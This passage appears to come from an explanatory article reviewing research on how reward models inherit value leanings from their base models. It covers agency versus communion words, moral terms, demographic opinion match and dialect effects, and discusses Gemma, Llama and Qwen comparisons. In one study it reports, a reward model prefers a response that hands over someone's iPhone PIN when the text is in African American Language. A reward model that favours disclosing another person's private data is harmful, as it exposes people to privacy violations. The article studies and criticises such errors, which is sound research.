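*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes a larger test by several of the same researchers. They reworded the original question to make 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from a dictionary compiled and validated by psychologists, which sorts words into agency ("success", "skills") and communion ("friends", "relationships"). For each reward model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

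On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. This rules out a fixed preference for certain words, because a model that scored "success" highly regardless of the prompt would also rank it highly as the worst thing in the world.

Cohen's *d* was 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The difference is also relative, because both groups had more communion (closeness) words than agency (achievement) words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models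 averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

The researchers repeated the test with a dictionary of moral terms. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The pattern stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those results may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

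Comparing finished reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama-based ones had 3 or 8 billion, and the developers used different data and methods. The researchers therefore looked for the same difference in the base models, then trained their own reward models under identical conditions.

### The same split before preference training

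They began with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded the log-probability each gave to 82 nouns as answers to the 54 prompts. Llama again ranked agency nouns higher on positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this split. Chat training can't have created it in the pretrained-only versions, though this part of the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

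To search the whole vocabulary for differences, the researchers treated the gap between two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward. Used directly, this measure gives extreme scores to junk. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the symbol. They therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

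$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 then scores 0.35, and the stray symbol scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the weighted measure recovered all ten.

In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. The token that most distinguished Gemma was a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" also had a higher weighted score than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Larger models may also put more probability on a single answer, which would increase the weighted score even if their leanings were no stronger.

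### How much preference data closes the gap

For the controlled experiment, the researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same settings and preference data. They used either about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They gave every reward model a scalar head and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss.

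In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stopped narrowing, with more than half of training left. The labels brought the models closer as the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". With Unified-Feedback, more data left a smaller gap, and overcoming the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

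That number doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the others didn't shrink during the Skywork run, and a gap remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs. The figures also come from one prompt and one pair of values. The researchers trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights, and full training might have moved the models further.

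A scalar head initially encodes nothing about freedom or love, so the values must reach it through the hidden states. Nobody has yet traced how this happens inside the network, but a simplified example shows one way it could. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for agency and one for communion, and a labeller prefers a reply that mentions both a friend's independence and the friendship to one that mentions neither. The hidden states for the two replies differ by (2, 1) in a base model that represents agency more strongly, and by (1, 2) in one that represents communion more strongly.

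One training step with a step size of 1 moves each new head from zero to half of that difference, which gives weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Let "Freedom" have the hidden state (2, 0) in the agency-heavy model and (1, 0) in the other, and let "Love" have (0, 1) and (0, 2). The agency-heavy model then scores "Freedom" at 2 and "Love" at 0.5, and the communion-heavy model reverses these scores. Both heads agree with the labeller, so only a comparison of independence with closeness would show which ranking the labeller shares.

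A reward model that replaces next-token prediction with a new head therefore still inherits the pretraining prior. It drops the pretrained output weights for words like "Yes", but the new head combines features learned in the same pretraining.

The prior can affect a chatbot twice if a developer builds the chatbot and the reward model from the same base. Suppose the chatbot starts with odds of two to one for "freedom" over "love", and the reward model has inherited a tendency to score "freedom" 0.7 higher. If training penalizes drift from the original model with weight β = 1, that difference in score doubles the chatbot's odds to four to one. The experiments measured only the reward models' scores, so nobody has measured how much of the difference would reach a chatbot in practice.

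### Keeping the language head to generalise better

Some developers deliberately preserve what the base model learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from Kumar and colleagues' finding that a new head can distort pretrained features. They added a reward head but kept the original output layer for predicting words, and trained both on the same hidden states:

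$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

The text loss falls when the model gives the preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> a higher probability, so training can't improve the reward by making the model worse at writing. The table shows accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma 2B. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column uses human preferences between chatbot responses.

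| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head only | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Reward head only | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Frozen features | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |

On the unfamiliar tests, adding the text loss helped more than a tenfold increase in preference data. Freezing the features gave the worst results, so the hidden states have to change, but apparently not too freely. However, in Wang and colleagues' GRAM experiments, the same kind of loss helped a larger Llama model and hurt a smaller one.

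Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to select the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the selections with another reward model trained on far more data. With reward models built on Mistral 7B, the text loss raised the average score of the selected responses from 0.5 to 1.5. But the scoring model was also built on Mistral 7B, so it may share those models' prior, as Gold may have in the story experiment.

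A method that protects useful knowledge in the hidden states could also protect the leanings in those states. Yang and colleagues trained both the Gemma-based model that put "love" first and the Llama-based one that put "freedom" first. Their training used more than 630,000 preferences, about six times as many as the largest controlled run, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* still reports a striking gap between reward models of this kind.

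The cause remains open, as the researchers say, because these models differed from the controlled runs in their data and training procedure as well. A direct test would repeat the run on 106,000 pairs with the text loss added. If the gap between Gemma and Llama returned, the loss would be responsible. Developers would then face a trade-off, because none of the accuracy tests in the table would detect the retained values.

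### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A study of language models, rather than reward models, offers further evidence on where such leanings come from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent.

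Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even the highest score is close to 0, so the pretrained model had more influence than the instruction data but left much of the variation unexplained. The result was the same for publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned on either OLMo's instruction data or the ShareGPT dataset.

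One of the biases is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. Neither pretrained model showed much of it, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After each model's original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. A bias that appears after fine-tuning can therefore depend on the pretrained model even if that model's own answers barely showed it.

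This complicates the earlier result that a chat version of Llama 3.1 was biased towards inaction while the pretrained version was not. Chat training brought out the bias, but the same training on another base might have had a different effect. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of pretraining text from the effects of architecture and size, since OLMo and T5 differ in all three.

### Whose opinions the scores match

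*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured whose views reward models share, which a leaning towards freedom or love doesn't show. It compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Elle scored each answer option with the reward model and used softmax to turn the scores into an opinion distribution. To calculate the match with a group, Elle divided the distance between the model's and the group's distributions by the largest possible distance, then subtracted the result from one. For example, if a model puts 60, 30 and 10 percent on "a lot", "some" and "none", and a group's answers divide 30, 40 and 30, the distance between them is half a step along the scale. The largest possible distance is two steps, so the match is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

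Overall match with people varied mainly by model, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across the seven models. They matched people with incomes under $30,000, people without a college education and Southerners relatively well. They matched Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal worst.

The method may exaggerate this agreement. Rewards have no fixed scale, and softmax turns closely spaced scores into nearly even probabilities. Those probabilities will match the groups whose members are most divided, whichever answers the model scores highest. Very conservative respondents were also among the worst matched, which fits this explanation better than a political leaning. The seven models differed in both base model and preference data, so the study can't show which produced the pattern.

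Elle then tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female." Three versions of this method had effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the description. These were mostly small, early reward models whose training had done little to teach them to use such a description. Prompts can have much more influence in a native format, as with Li and colleagues' endogenous reward, which changed sharply with the field named in the system prompt.

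*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) also reports large differences between demographic groups, in an audit of nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. It proposes a way to reduce these differences.

### The same request in another dialect

Dialect is a clearer test than opinion because researchers can change a text's dialect and keep its meaning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules checked by speakers of African American Language to translate RewardBench prompts and responses into that dialect. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translated text, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but the response that gave out the PIN when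 it was in African American Language.

It is less certain that the models are biased against the dialect itself. All 17 scored responses lower when they were translated into the dialect, but the translation used rules that can produce unnatural sentences, and the lower scores may reflect that. Mire and colleagues also tested tweets and speech by people who use the dialect, paired with human translations into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models scored these texts without a prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

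In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for the source of such differences in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Pretraining gradients differed more between two dialect versions of the same reasoning problem than between two unrelated documents in standard English. In the instruction-tuned versions of the models, a simple classifier could identify the dialect from the hidden state with at least 99 percent accuracy, so a new reward head could easily learn to use dialect as a cue. Reward models scored words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English, but they often penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems, depending on the task and the model.

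### Errors and open disagreements

Almost anyone would call some of these preferences errors, such as favoring a different answer to a request for someone else's PIN because the dialect is different, or treating a word as a better description because it is common. Developers can look for such errors without taking a moral position, by rewording a text and checking whether the score changes.

That test can't settle whether freedom should rank above love. Thoughtful people disagree about it, and neither the Llama-based nor the Gemma-based ranking is a mistake like the PIN answer. The problem is how the reward model acquired its ranking. Developers present its scores as learned from human preferences, yet two models trained on identical preferences ranked these values differently. Either the preference labels didn't determine the ranking or training failed to capture what they contained, and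 in both cases the ranking came from the base model.

Developers rarely choose a base model for its values, but they already have reason to choose carefully for accuracy. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that a better base could improve performance by up to 14 percent over the most common choice. A developer who switches from Llama to Gemma for a few points of accuracy may also change how the reward model weighs independence against closeness, without any benchmark showing it.

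A developer could make use of the disagreement between base models by training two reward models on the same labels from different bases, collecting the pairs of responses they rank differently, and asking people which response in each pair is better. For the friend's dull novel, one reply might stress that the friend is free to decide what to do with an honest opinion, and another that the friendship matters more than the book. Nobody has tested whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models would rank such replies differently, and one-word answers to broad questions are weak evidence that they would. If they did, the labellers' answers would replace a preference that came from the base model.

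Two base models can also share a leaning. Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion, so comparing only those two would hide much of that leaning. Averaging the scores of several reward models has the same weakness, because the result depends on which companies' models the developer included.
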